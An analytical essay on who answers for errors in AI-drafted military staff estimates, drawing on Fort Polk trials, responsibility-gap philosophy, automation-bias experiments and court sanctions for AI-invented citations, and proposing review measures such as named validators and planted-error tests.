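The 101st Airborne brigade at Fort Polk had AI process more than 25,000 short reports from drones and other sources over ten days, according to Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026). At two minutes each, reading 2,500 reports a day would take 83 hours, or about ten people working eight-hour shifts. An imperfect summary that officers partly check may well be better than thousands of reports that nobody has time to read.

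When the chief doesn't fully check a draft, however, it matters whether a person or a machine wrote it. A captain who writes an estimate by hand has to find each figure, and may notice that the fuel table is for road marches before the chief reviews the draft. With a machine draft, the chief may be the first person to look at any of the 60 claims.

Machine drafting can also save enough time to review the draft. If an estimate takes four hours to write by hand and ten minutes with a model, an officer could spend two hours checking all 60 claims and still finish almost two hours sooner than by hand. The savings on Michael's congressional report are much larger. A tenth of the 195 hours saved would be enough to check 585 claims at two minutes each, and the whole job would still take about an eighth of the original time.

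The brigade did save time. Its commander, Col. Ryan Bell, told reporters that the staff could spend more time on war gaming, and that the battalions had their defensive orders ready 72 hours ahead and could rehearse. The brigade's planners wrote for the Modern War Institute that the tools took over the work of keeping timelines and tables consistent after every change, so officers could assess the plan itself. The brigade's section chiefs also caught errors in the drafts, as a disciplined staff should.

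But a staff has to decide to spend the time saved by machine drafting on checking. War games and rehearsals improve a plan, but they don't replace checking its inputs. A headquarters can also use the time to demand more products or to manage with fewer people. Glassman said the Pentagon had lost "some really, really good people" and that the downward pressure was "not going away", so some of the hours GenAI.mil saves may already be making up for the work those people did.

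## Who should answer for a machine-drafted estimate?

The officer who forwards a machine-drafted estimate should answer for it first, but only for what they had a real chance to check or to warn the commander about. If someone else took that chance away, by setting an impossible deadline or by not giving the tool access to the right table, that person should answer for doing so.

This is a moral judgment, and a court or a general might decide differently. It also depends on distinguishing accountability from blame, because an officer can be accountable for an estimate without having done anything wrong.

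The four competing views are that the forwarding officer should answer in full, that the commander should, that everyone who shaped the estimate shares responsibility, and that nobody fully deserves blame. Most of the writing that developed these views is about armed robots or Pentagon paperwork, so applying them to a fuel estimate takes some care.

### Forwarding as vouching

The case for holding the forwarding officer fully accountable is that forwarding an estimate means vouching for it, whoever wrote it. The commander can't inspect the consumption tables and relies on the section's name being on the estimate. If "the model wrote it" were an excuse, the commander would have to find out who wrote each paragraph before believing any of it.

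Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, defend a much bolder kind of vouching. They imagine armed robots that choose their own goals, so that nobody who built or deployed them controls what they do. A president or general could still agree in advance to take responsibility, much as a ship's captain accepts blame for the officers aboard even when the captain did nothing to cause their actions. Champagne and Tonkens call this a "blank check". Someone who will be punished for the robots' mistakes has a good reason to make sure they behave, and if nobody is willing to accept that responsibility, the army shouldn't deploy the robots.

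A logistics officer who sends an estimate is connected to it without any such agreement. But the point about willingness still applies. If no logistics officer in a division would put their name to a model's fuel estimates, that is some evidence that the model is unreliable.

But Champagne and Tonkens require informed and unforced consent. They argue that whoever forces a person to sign is the one responsible. A general can decline to use the robots, but a staff officer has much less choice when superiors want AI in the daily routine and the estimate is due at six. By this reasoning, a chief of staff who orders an officer to sign an unchecked draft takes on much of the responsibility for it.

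An officer can vouch for an estimate in two ways. One is to accept punishment if it proves wrong, which requires no knowledge of the estimate itself. The other is to claim grounds for trusting it. The commander needs the second, because if a fuel estimate is wrong, punishing the logistics officer won't refuel the stalled brigade. An officer who had no chance to check the draft can only offer the first.

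A defender of full accountability could reply that officers control what they vouch for when they sign. An officer who writes "stock confirmed at 0500, consumption rate unconfirmed" vouches for the stock figure and explicitly excludes the consumption rate. This is a good reply, but it narrows the position, because the officer now answers in full only for what they claimed, which may be less than everything on the page.

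### Is a model's draft like a junior officer's?

Section chiefs have always forwarded work they didn't write. Suppose a chief receives the same wrong answer of 72 hours, based on the road-march rate, from a captain and from a model. The chief has four reasons to trust the captain's draft, and they apply only partly to the model's.

The chief can ask the captain where the rate came from, and the captain will remember looking it up in a table. The chief can also ask a model and get an answer. If the software links each figure to its source, that answer may be easier to check than the captain's memory. Without the link, the model may produce a plausible explanation that is unrelated to the figure's real source.

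The chief knows how the captain's past estimates turned out. For a model, Nichols (2026) suggests in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* that commanders use published test results as the record. Nichols, an Air Force cyber officer, looked at results from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, and found them very uneven. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded six times out of six on a robotics task that takes 30 hours, but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A captain who can plan a division's supply can almost certainly read the title of a table, but a model that succeeds at a hard task may still fail at an easy one. A model's record may also stop applying when the vendor updates the model.

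A captain who sends up a bad figure risks a poor evaluation, and so has a reason to look twice. A commander can take an AI agent off a mission, but as Nichols puts it, "it has no career to end". Sparrow (2007) argues in *Killer robots* that docking a machine's wages, locking it up or destroying it would not be punishment unless the machine could suffer. Developers can train a model to check its figures without frightening it, so the lack of punishment matters less for the quality of the draft than it might seem. It matters more after a mistake, because the model can't take a share of the blame.

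**Learning from correction.** After the chief corrects a captain, the captain probably won't confuse the two tables again. A model may repeat the mistake in the next conversation unless someone has saved the correction where the model will read it. Only retraining changes the model itself, and a logistics officer can't usually arrange that. But if the developer fixes the model, every copy improves at once.

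Every copy can share a flaw, too. Nichols points out that one soldier's bad day doesn't affect a thousand others, while many agents may run on the same model. Suppose a division has three brigades, and each brigade's fuel estimate has a 10 percent chance of using the wrong table. If three captains work independently, the chance that all three get it wrong is

$$0.1^3 = 0.001$$

or one in a thousand. If all three brigades use the same model on the same files, and the copies always err together, the chance is one in ten. The captains are more likely to produce at least one wrong estimate (about 27 percent, against 10), but the division can recover more easily from one stalled brigade than from three. Estimates that disagree also warn the division that something is wrong. Three copies of the same mistake agree perfectly.

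An officer who forwards an estimate has a greater duty to check it when a model drafted it, because the model isn't accountable for its choices. A captain who picks a consumption table is accountable for that choice, but when a model picks the table, the chief who forwards the estimate has to check the table personally.

A model has no career to worry about, but this weakens the case for blaming the officer only when the officer couldn't do the extra work that results. It doesn't excuse a chief who had two hours and both tables. The case for blame is weaker if the chief had only 15 minutes, because the chief took over the captain's job of finding the figures without getting the captain's time to do it.

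Pfaff (2026), of the Army War College, argues in *From Reliability to Fit* against treating a model as a staff officer whose estimate is either accurate or not. Pfaff thinks that understanding in a headquarters is spread across people, software and procedures, and that what matters is whether the whole arrangement copes with its surroundings. Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have right answers, and mysteries, which don't. The brigade's consumption rate is close to a puzzle, but whether the enemy will raid the supply road is closer to a mystery, because nobody can verify a forecast in advance and a plan that fails may still have been the best one available.

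An officer can confirm that a rate comes from the right table, but can vouch for a forecast only by saying that the reasoning behind it is sound. A person still has to answer for the estimate, because a commander can't reprimand the process that produced it.

Businesses have faced the same question. When the bank BNY introduced its first "digital employee" in 2025, it kept accountability with its people (Fortune, 2026). According to the article, when people treat an agent as an expert, the main risk is that they will defer to it.

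### The commander who owns the risk

Nichols thinks the commander who fields an agent takes on the accountability that the agent can't bear. People who receive delegated authority become answerable for how they use it. Agents can receive tasks and even give tasks to other agents, but they can't become answerable. Nichols wants to stop anyone from avoiding responsibility by blaming their agents.

There are other good reasons for the commander to answer for the estimate. Only the commander can decide whether to attack on an unconfirmed figure, and doctrine already makes commanders responsible for whatever their staffs do. According to Sparrow, the usual military view treats autonomous weapons like long-range artillery, where whoever orders the firing accepts that some shells will land off target and answers for the deaths. Similarly, a commander who lets the staff use a model accepts that some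 of its estimates will be wrong.

An artillery officer knows roughly how widely the shells scatter, but nobody can tell the brigade commander how often a reviewed, machine-drafted fuel estimate is wrong, because nobody seems to have measured it. Without knowing the size of that risk, the commander cannot meaningfully accept it.

Holding only the commander accountable could also make review worse. The commander reads estimates from every section and can't trace all their figures, while the officers who could trace them would have less reason to. Nichols admits that a commander of agents has more subordinates than ever and fewer humans to share the burden.

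Nichols's own experience is weak evidence about headquarters because it comes from a hobby, running dozens of agents in a basement to look for underpriced computer hardware. Nichols acknowledges that nobody else audits the results and that conditions in a basement differ from those on a battlefield.

The best reply on Nichols's behalf is that accountability should pass to the nearest person with authority over the agent, who often isn't the brigade commander. If a captain asks a model for a fuel estimate, that person is the captain, who set the task. Even the experimental agent units that Nichols proposes would have ten people each, including a technical certifying officer and a lawyer, so their commanders would not be checking everything alone. On this reading, the brigade commander is the nearest accountable person only when an agent reports to the commander directly. The staff are accountable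 for an ordinary draft, while the commander still answers to the division for the attack.

### Everyone who shaped the work

By the time a draft reaches the forwarding officer, other people have chosen the tool, set the deadline and decided how many officers the section has. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026), a civilian planner at the Pentagon, argues that accountability depends on more than who wrote the prompt. Canter worries that agencies will learn to say "the computer did it", and that staff won't be able to explain a conclusion because they copied it from a model.

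Canter describes a task that shows why the last person to handle a piece of work may not be the most to blame, but doesn't give a formula for dividing responsibility. A department's deputy head signed a memo ordering staff to merge several streams of reports into a new decision tool, and left office days later. The memo listed no contact. Offices misrouted the task several times, so it was weeks overdue when it reached Canter, and it depended on technical systems that didn't exist. The last officer's diligence could hardly have saved it. Canter thinks too much automation would probably have made a bad idea look legitimate.

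Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) argue in *Integrators at War* that when something goes wrong, people usually blame a design fault or user error and overlook another group, the integrators. Integrators fit a system into an organization and work between its developers and its users.

One example from Müller and colleagues is Japanese naval codes in the Second World War. In 1942 the Americans suspected that the codeword "AF" meant Midway, so they broadcast a false message that the island was short of water. The Japanese then reported that AF was running low on water, which confirmed the suspicion. Müller and colleagues blame poor integration, because better training would have taught users to vary their codewords.

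Müller and colleagues write about decisions to go to war, but a brigade's drafting tool also needs an integrator, who decides which folders it searches and whether it shows the title of the table behind each figure. If the integrator leaves the attack table out of the search, every logistics officer who uses the tool will get the wrong rate. The vendor may share the responsibility if it knew of a fault and hid it.

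When cutting staff, Richards and Arrington would largely spare the officers who answer for the work. A general who cuts those officers too is, knowingly or not, reducing the time for checking, and should answer for that decision.

Spreading responsibility this widely risks leaving nobody accountable. The officer can blame the deadline, the chief of staff can blame the division, and the division can blame the tool. Even an officer who would not have opened the consumption table with more time can blame having only 15 minutes.

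But each person can answer fully for their own decision, because blame isn't a fixed amount that people have to divide. If two officers each fail to make a check that would have caught the error, neither is half as careless because of the other. For each person, investigators can ask whether the wrong figure would have reached the commander if that person had acted reasonably, and whether the person could have known that at the time. By this test, they would clear a chief of staff who set a tight deadline because the enemy was approaching, but would judge one who set it so that the slides could go out early much more harshly.

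### When nobody fully deserves blame

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that nobody can fairly be blamed for some machine errors. To be responsible for an action, people must know the relevant facts and be free to choose among suitable alternatives. Machines that learn can deprive everyone involved of that knowledge and control.

One of Matthias's examples is a vehicle on Mars that learns which ground is safe to cross and then drives into a hole. The operator did not command it to drive there. The programmer wrote a sound program, but the vehicle chose its route from experience it gathered on Mars, which the programmer could not have predicted.

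Sparrow applies a similar argument to war. Suppose an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering. It would be unfair to blame the programmers, who couldn't predict or control the choice, or the officer who sent the aircraft. Blaming the machine is pointless if it can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong, because someone must be able to answer for the people they kill.

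Sparrow thinks a version of the problem remains even with a human reviewer. A fighter pilot may decide whether to fire by looking at icons that an AI has labeled friend or foe. If a label is wrong, it is unclear whether the pilot is responsible for the result. A brigade commander who reads "72 hours" is in much the same position.

Matthias calls it a "trivial solution" to have a human expert verify the machine's output and take responsibility for it. Matthias gives the example of a machine that diagnoses lung cancer where there are no experienced pathologists, and argues that nobody would need such a machine if every one could have an expert beside it.

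In most staff work, the officer who forwards a machine-drafted estimate can check it. A brigade, for example, already has a logistics officer and may use a model because checking a draft takes less time than writing one. The case for holding the officer accountable is much weaker when the section uses a model because it has no expert. An artillery officer filling in as logistics planner can sign the estimate but can't verify much of it. Officers can also verify less of what they sign when AI agents update estimates faster than anyone can read them.

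Several philosophers deny the responsibility gap or narrow it. Champagne and Tonkens would fill it by having someone agree in advance to take responsibility. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command can solve the problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish several gaps, including one in culpability and one in public accountability. An inquiry that explained how the road-march rate got into the estimate could close the gap in public accountability without finding anyone culpable.

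In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that there is too much responsibility, not too little. Kiener starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of their own. It would still be callous for the driver to walk away. The parents are entitled to ask what happened, and the driver owes them an answer. Under Kiener's rule, people must answer for harm that they caused and had a duty to guard against, even if they took every reasonable precaution. Showing that they took care can clear them of blame.

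Kiener admits that this argument isn't conclusive, and most philosophers don't recognize answerability without fault as real moral responsibility. But the idea fits staff work well. A logistics officer who checked everything that time allowed still owes the commander an explanation of how the wrong rate got through, and can give one without admitting guilt.

Having nobody to blame is also easier to accept for a wrong fuel estimate than for an unlawful killing. Matthias notes that if a technician on Earth loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. Sparrow accepts that blameless accidents happen in war, but objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to hold responsible. By that standard, an army can accept an occasional blameless fuel error. But if its drafting system regularly produces errors that nobody could have caught,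 the people who keep using it know this and are no longer blameless.

### The moral crumple zone

People may blame the nearest human even when that human had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person operating the technology takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

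Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core. The operators relied on the level in a different tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. The press at first blamed human error, although managers had ignored recurring trouble with the plant's filters.

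The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the automation handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The nose rose so far that the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped, only to come back whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake. News reports focused on the pilots, though Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them.

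Elish also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25 radiation machine to give patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technicians that it had delivered no dose. The technicians could not see the fault, and the press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, investigators had studied them for months and found the manufacturer at fault.

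Staff officers differ from these operators because they can usually refuse to sign, and pausing to think does not cause a crash. An officer who has two hours, both tables and permission to send the draft back has plenty of information and control, so calling that officer a moral crumple zone would excuse carelessness.

The idea fits much better when the officer has 15 minutes, the attack table is on another network and the estimate goes out at six regardless. This officer can still refuse to sign, but that might mean disobeying an order, which can carry a far heavier penalty than negligence. Refusing wouldn't help the commander much either, since the attack still needs a fuel estimate.

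It is therefore fairer to ask whether the officer could have warned the commander than whether they could have refused to forward the estimate. Writing "rate unconfirmed" takes a few seconds and usually breaks no order. An officer who knew that nobody had checked the rate and kept quiet deserves some blame, even if there was no time to look it up. But blaming that officer for the wrong rate itself, without asking why they could not consult the table, would create a moral crumple zone.

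Rules can make this more likely. Elish notes that US regulations have for decades made the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, although automation has taken over much of the flying. The Army memorandum's phrase "sole responsibility" could have the same effect if investigators take it as a reason not to look beyond the user.

### Four answers to one wrong figure

Suppose the brigade attacks on the 72-hour estimate and runs out of fuel after 48. The four views give different answers depending on how the figure reached the commander:

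| View | The officer had two hours and both tables, but didn't look | The officer had 15 minutes, couldn't open the attack table and gave no warning | An agent sent the figure straight to the commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forwarding officer answers in full | The officer | The officer | No forwarding officer exists |
| The commander answers | The commander | The commander | The commander |
| Everyone who shaped the work answers | Mainly the officer | The officer for the silence; others for the deadline and the missing table | Whoever let the figure bypass the staff |
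| Nobody fully deserves blame | Doesn't apply, because the officer could have found the error | Perhaps nobody, for the wrong rate | Perhaps nobody |

The careless officer is an easy case. Even someone who believes in responsibility gaps should accept that this officer could have found and reported the right rate. The commander's accountability to the division doesn't change that.

The four views differ most on the case of the rushed officer, where spreading responsibility gives the fairest result. Blaming only the officer would leave the next logistics officer with the same deadline and the same missing table. The officer still bears some responsibility, because giving a warning would have taken only seconds.

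When an agent sends the figure directly, the commander has no signature to rely on, and Nichols's view becomes much more persuasive. The commander may not know that the staff never saw the figure, in which case the person who designed the system that way has more to answer for. If the commander approved the design knowing that nobody would review the figures, the commander answers for that choice as well as for the attack.

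## Which measures make staff review more reliable?

The most promising measures make one named officer trace the few important figures back to their sources, and give that officer time to do it. The threat of punishment may make people check the figures, but it can't help an officer without access to the right table. Much of the evidence comes from students, pilots, forecasters and office workers, and some of the measures are proposals based only on staff experience.

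### Does answering for accuracy make people check?

People often follow a machine even when they could easily see that it is wrong. In *Automation*, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights and responded to events on their instruments. Half had an automated aid that announced the events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the instruments never did. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, they followed it in about four cases out of six. Of the six events the aid failed to announce, they missed 2.4 on average, while students without an aid missed 0.2.

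In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tried to reduce these errors by telling some participants that they would have to answer for their performance. Those held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors of both kinds.

Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only one other study of accountability among people working with automation. In that study, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017), 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with help from an automated aid. Students made more errors when the aid was right 60 percent of the time than when it was right 80 percent of the time, unless they had to account for their work.

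Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on pilots in simulated flights with computerized cockpits and found no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more. Staff officers probably resemble these pilots more than they resemble students, because they have a professional reputation to protect, so an extra threat of being held accountable may add little.

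*When humans stop thinking*, by Le and Kunz, reports the six experiments closest to reviewing a machine draft, with 1,370 people. In the first, participants checked four AI-written posts for a clothing shop. Two of the posts were wrong, including one that said the shop was open around the clock. Some participants had to check thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager, while others only had to do a basic check.

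People who felt less accountable were more complacent, and complacent people accepted more of the wrong posts. The effect was small. With each one-point drop in how accountable people felt, the odds of accepting the wrong opening hours rose by about 17 percent through complacency, and the instructions had changed how accountable people felt by less than half a point. Le and Kunz based this analysis on how accountable people felt, not on which instructions they received, so the link may only reflect that careless people felt less accountable.

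In a later experiment, low accountability increased complacency most clearly when the task was complicated and participants had several other urgent jobs, conditions found in most headquarters. It is still unclear how long the benefit of accountability lasts because, as Wilkins points out, most of the experiments were short. They can't show whether an officer would still check the consumption table after forty estimates.

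### Judging officers by results or by method

A commander can judge a logistics officer by whether the estimates turn out right, which psychologists call outcome accountability, or by whether the officer prepared them properly, which they call process accountability. Many psychologists have favored process accountability because people who fear a bad result may think less clearly.

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, tested both over ten months. They randomly assigned 1,850 people to be judged by outcome, process or a mixture of the two, and asked up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of a forecast. Someone who gives a 75 percent chance to an event that then happens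 scores

$$(1 - 0.75)^2 + (0 - 0.25)^2 = 0.125$$

and a lower score is better. The combined forecasts of the outcome group scored 0.28, those of the mixed group 0.30 and those of the process group 0.33.

Forecasters who were not held accountable scored 0.41, and Chang and colleagues estimate from this that outcome accountability improved accuracy about twice as much as process accountability. That estimate is less certain than the ranking of the three groups, because the forecasters who were not held accountable joined separately and received no training. But forecasters under process accountability wrote explanations that did more to improve other people's forecasts.

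In Le and Kunz's experiment on warranty claims, complacent participants were more inclined to accept a faulty AI-written letter if their employer judged them on following procedure, but not if it judged them on results. Le and Kunz suggest that people can mistake following the steps for thinking about the answer, much as Army officers learned to treat training certificates as paperwork.

These results are compatible with the principle that a bad outcome alone doesn't prove bad advice, because the forecasters answered dozens of questions, enough for good and bad luck to even out. A brigade that runs out of fuel once provides only one result, and its staff could be punished for a shortage caused by an ambush. A logistics section could get a fairer measure by predicting each day's fuel use during exercises and comparing it with what the brigade burned. If the model predicts 30,000 gallons for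 every day of attack and the brigade burns about 45,000, the section will discover within a few days that the rate is wrong.

The section would also need to record where its figures came from so that it could find out why a prediction failed. This is roughly the mixed system that Chang and colleagues tested. It takes a few minutes a day, and staff would have to be willing to keep a record that could embarrass them.

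### What sanctions have done for lawyers

A lawyer who signs a court filing vouches for it, much as a forwarding officer vouches for an estimate, and courts can punish lawyers who cite invented cases. New Mexico's supreme court held the lawyer Stephen Aarons in contempt over a murder appeal that relied partly on witnesses who didn't exist. Aarons admitted using ChatGPT to prepare the brief and signing it unverified. The court fined him $5,000 and referred him to the disciplinary board, according to Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026).

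The threat of punishment doesn't stop everyone. Yellowhammer News' *Alabama Supreme Court drops the gavel on lawyer who apparently used AI* describes a lawyer who apologized in a footnote for citing invented cases, promised it wouldn't happen again, and cited two more in the next sentence.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI invented. It held 712 decisions in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 1,522 at the end of May 2026. By October 10 it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States (Vaquill AI, 2026).

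The count is a running total, so it would keep rising even if sanctions prevented most of the problem. Its rise therefore doesn't show that sanctions have failed. New entries arrived at a fairly steady rate, about five a day both from December to May and from May to October.

The count also doesn't show how many filings lawyers drafted with AI. If that number rose tenfold while invented citations tripled, the number of invented citations per AI-drafted filing would have fallen by 70 percent. Courts may also be catching a larger share than before, since judges now know what to look for and Charlotin has built a tool that checks references automatically. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) adds that nobody knows how many cases the courts miss.

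Of the 50 most recent decisions the database listed at the end of May, 30 involved people representing themselves, who have no license to lose. Only two of the 20 entries involving lawyers showed a fine, although several courts were still waiting for an explanation. To find out whether sanctions work, researchers would need to compare how often AI-assisted filings contain invented citations in courts that punish them severely and in courts that don't.

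Courts have also had to divide blame among lawyers who handled the same filing. In Delaware, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but penalized only two. The third had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. That lawyer's position was similar to that of the officer with 15 minutes, and the judge seems to have given some weight to the lack of time.

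LMICK's *Sixth Circuit Signals Zero Tolerance for AI Hallucinations in Appellate Practice* reports that a federal appeals court held that lawyers can't leave verification to other staff or rely blindly on reputable software. According to ComplexDiscovery, a judge in Washington, D.C., said supervisors may also be held responsible if they neglected training and oversight.

A similar failure occurred in a civilian court case about military health insurance. A government lawyer representing the Defense Department filed a response with invented quotations. The judge ordered leaders of the lawyer's office to explain why the whole office shouldn't share responsibility, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Prosecutor Used Fabricated Quotes in Court Filing* (2026). The plaintiff, a retired Air Force colonel and former military lawyer, noticed the errors, FindLaw reports.

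As that episode shows, the main difference between a court and a staff is how easily mistakes are caught. The other side in a lawsuit has every reason to look for them, and anyone with a legal database can check in a minute whether a case exists. Nobody inside a headquarters has the same incentive to attack the fuel estimate, and a wrong road-march rate can be a real number from a real table, so checking that it exists won't reveal the error. Sanctions should therefore work less well on staff errors than on invented citations, because officers are less likely to be caught and honest ones are less likely to know that something is wrong.

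### One name for each product

In their Modern War Institute article, the three captains who took AI tools to Fort Polk want every brigade to name a validator for each class of product, keep a single authoritative version of its information, and track changes. They think a brigade that adopts AI without these measures is worse off than one that doesn't adopt it, though their evidence is a single training rotation.

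Naming one person to check the consumption rate should stop a captain, a major and a section chief from each assuming that another has done it. Le and Kunz provide some indirect support. They told some participants that they were scheduling as part of a team and others that they were working alone. Complacent participants were less willing than others to check the AI's schedule, but only if they thought they were part of a team.

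A validator who knows logistics and opens the consumption table would catch the fuel error, but naming a validator guarantees very little by itself. The validator needs enough time, access to the sources and permission to hold the estimate back. Otherwise the review is nominal, and the brigade has only chosen who will take the blame. The validator also needs a deputy, because a headquarters works through the night and one person can't cover every shift.

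The captains would also forbid a model to write the commander's intent, choose the decisive operation, or produce anything that needs a commander's approval unless a person explicitly validates it. They want the unit to put these limits in its standing procedures before it faces the pressure of an operation. The ban adds little work, since a commander's intent is short. It wouldn't have caught the fuel error, which was in a supporting estimate, but it gives the staff a human-written statement of purpose to compare the drafts against.

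### Thinking before reading the draft

Canter recommends that staff officers work out the who, what, when, where and why of a problem themselves before they open an AI tool to break it into parts. Canter bases this advice on experience of staff work in Washington, not on an experiment.

A logistics officer might take a minute or two to write "attack, 60 hours until the convoy, need the cross-country rate" before asking for a draft. When the draft comes back with 30,000 gallons a day, the officer can ask whether that figure uses the cross-country rate. The cadets who committed to an answer before seeing the machine's advice rarely switched to a wrong one, which is somewhat encouraging.

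Framing doesn't help a section chief who first sees the estimate when it is finished, but the chief could ask the officer to defend it aloud without the text. An officer who understands the estimate can explain what the 30,000 gallons covers, why that figure applies to this attack, and what would make the estimate wrong. An officer who has only read a fluent paragraph will probably struggle to explain why the figure applies.

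Wilkins cites a review which found that accountability usually works best when people know about it before they decide and don't know what their audience thinks. The chief should therefore announce the defence before the officer reviews the draft, and avoid hinting at the right answer. In Wilkins's own experiment, 20 people expected an interview after a computer game and 20 thought nobody was collecting data. The two groups played differently and got significantly different scores, though Wilkins doesn't consider the result conclusive.

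A spoken defence takes five minutes for one estimate but 100 minutes for 20, so a chief would have to reserve it for those the commander will act on. It also favors confident speakers. An officer who has memorized the road-march table can defend the wrong figure fluently, and the chief will catch the mistake only by asking what kind of movement the table describes.

### Spending 15 minutes well

An officer who can't check everything should start where a check is likely to prevent the most harm for the time it takes:

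$$\text{value of a check} = \frac{\text{chance the figure is wrong} \times \text{cost if it is wrong}}{\text{minutes needed}}$$

This assumes that the check always finds the error. Here is how it might work for the fuel estimate, with invented figures and with cost measured in hours that the brigade loses:

| What to check | Chance it is wrong | Hours lost if wrong | Minutes needed | Hours saved per minute |
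|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption rate | 10% | 12 | 5 | 0.24 |
| Convoy's arrival time | 10% | 6 | 3 | 0.20 |
| Division | 1% | 12 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Time of the stock count | 5% | 4 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Unit numbers in an annex | 20% | 0.1 | 10 | 0.002 |

The first four checks take 11 minutes. The officer should check the unit numbers last because, although they are the most likely to be wrong, they hardly matter in this case. In an order that controls artillery fire, a wrong unit number could kill people, so the officer would check those numbers first.

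The method depends on the officer's guesses about how likely each figure is to be wrong. An officer who is certain that the consumption rate is right will put its chance of error at zero and never check it. It is safer to ask how much each figure would have to change to reverse the conclusion. A change of only about 20 percent in the consumption rate would reverse it, so even an officer who trusts the rate should check it.

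A list that the officer builds from the text of the estimate won't include what the estimate omits. A short set of standing questions, such as whether the enemy can reach the supply road, would cover the most dangerous omissions.

Chang and colleagues also trained their forecasters to set priorities by putting effort where it was most likely to help. Earlier research had found that this kind of training improved accuracy, but the training covered many other techniques too, so the finding is little evidence about the effect of setting priorities.

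### Planting errors on purpose

A headquarters can find out how good its review is by putting known errors into drafts and counting how many the reviewers find. Suppose an exercise controller plants 20 errors in a week's estimates and the section catches 14, or 70 percent. If it also catches seven real errors, and those are as hard to find as the planted ones, the drafts probably contained about ten:

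$$\frac{7}{0.7} = 10$$

About three real errors therefore got through. At Fort Polk, this method would have let the captains estimate how many errors their section chiefs missed.

Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate of a section's detection rate. If the section catches 14, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48 to 85 percent. The result also depends on which errors the controller plants. A section that catches 14 misspelled unit names may still miss every figure taken from a wrong table, so the controller should plant figures from wrong tables, old stock counts and missing threats, and report the results for each kind separately.

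Researchers have for years planted errors to measure how well people review, as in the experiments with mammograms and AI judgments. In visual search, planted targets also helped people find similar ones. A few wrong tables planted in an earlier exercise could have revealed that the section didn't check for such errors, though they wouldn't have corrected the fuel estimate on the day of the attack.

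An error planted to test reviewers could reach a real commander. A unit should therefore plant errors only in exercises, or have a controller remove them all before the estimate leaves the section. Reviewers should know that the practice exists, or they may reasonably feel that their superiors are setting traps for them.

Brigades may have to run these tests themselves. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the Pentagon's main testing office lost about half its staff in 2025 and hasn't adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months. Canter suggests hiring dedicated staff to check the quality of AI output. They would also be well suited to plant the errors and record the results.

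### A second model and a label

A second model can review a draft in seconds and is not affected by fatigue. Canter recommends a tool that acts as a devil's advocate, and the brigade's executive officer at Fort Polk used one to prepare awkward questions for a meeting.

The second model's chance of catching the fuel error depends mostly on which documents it receives. If it has only the draft, it can do little more than repeat the division. With both consumption tables, it has a good chance of detecting the mismatch, especially if someone prompts it to list each figure's source and the conditions under which the figure applies.

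Suppose one model drafts estimates and uses the wrong table in 10 percent of them, and a second model checks the drafts and misses that error one time in five. If the second model's failures are independent of the first's, 2 percent of drafts still contain the error. If both models search the same incomplete files, the error could remain in all 10 percent. An officer therefore gains more by giving the second model better sources than by having it reread the draft.

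People also have to use the criticism. *From Text to Trust* (2025) reports an experiment in which a language model analyzed another system's predictions about people's incomes and whether offenders would commit new crimes. Showing participants this analysis didn't significantly change their accuracy or how much they relied on the predictions. The researchers suspected that the amount of analysis was part of the problem, and a later version that selected which parts to show worked better.

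*Engaging with AI* (2025) also reports mixed results. Participants followed wrong advice less when they could see how confident the AI was, but seeing its past performance seemed to make them rely on it more, even when it was wrong. A second model should therefore probably give the officer two or three pointed questions rather than another page to read.

Labels are even easier to add. A section chief who sees that a model drafted the estimate knows that perhaps no person chose the consumption rate, but must still act on that information. The West Point cadets responded almost identically to advice from a person and from an algorithm, so an "AI-assisted" label may change very little, although the Israeli soldiers were warier of a machine.

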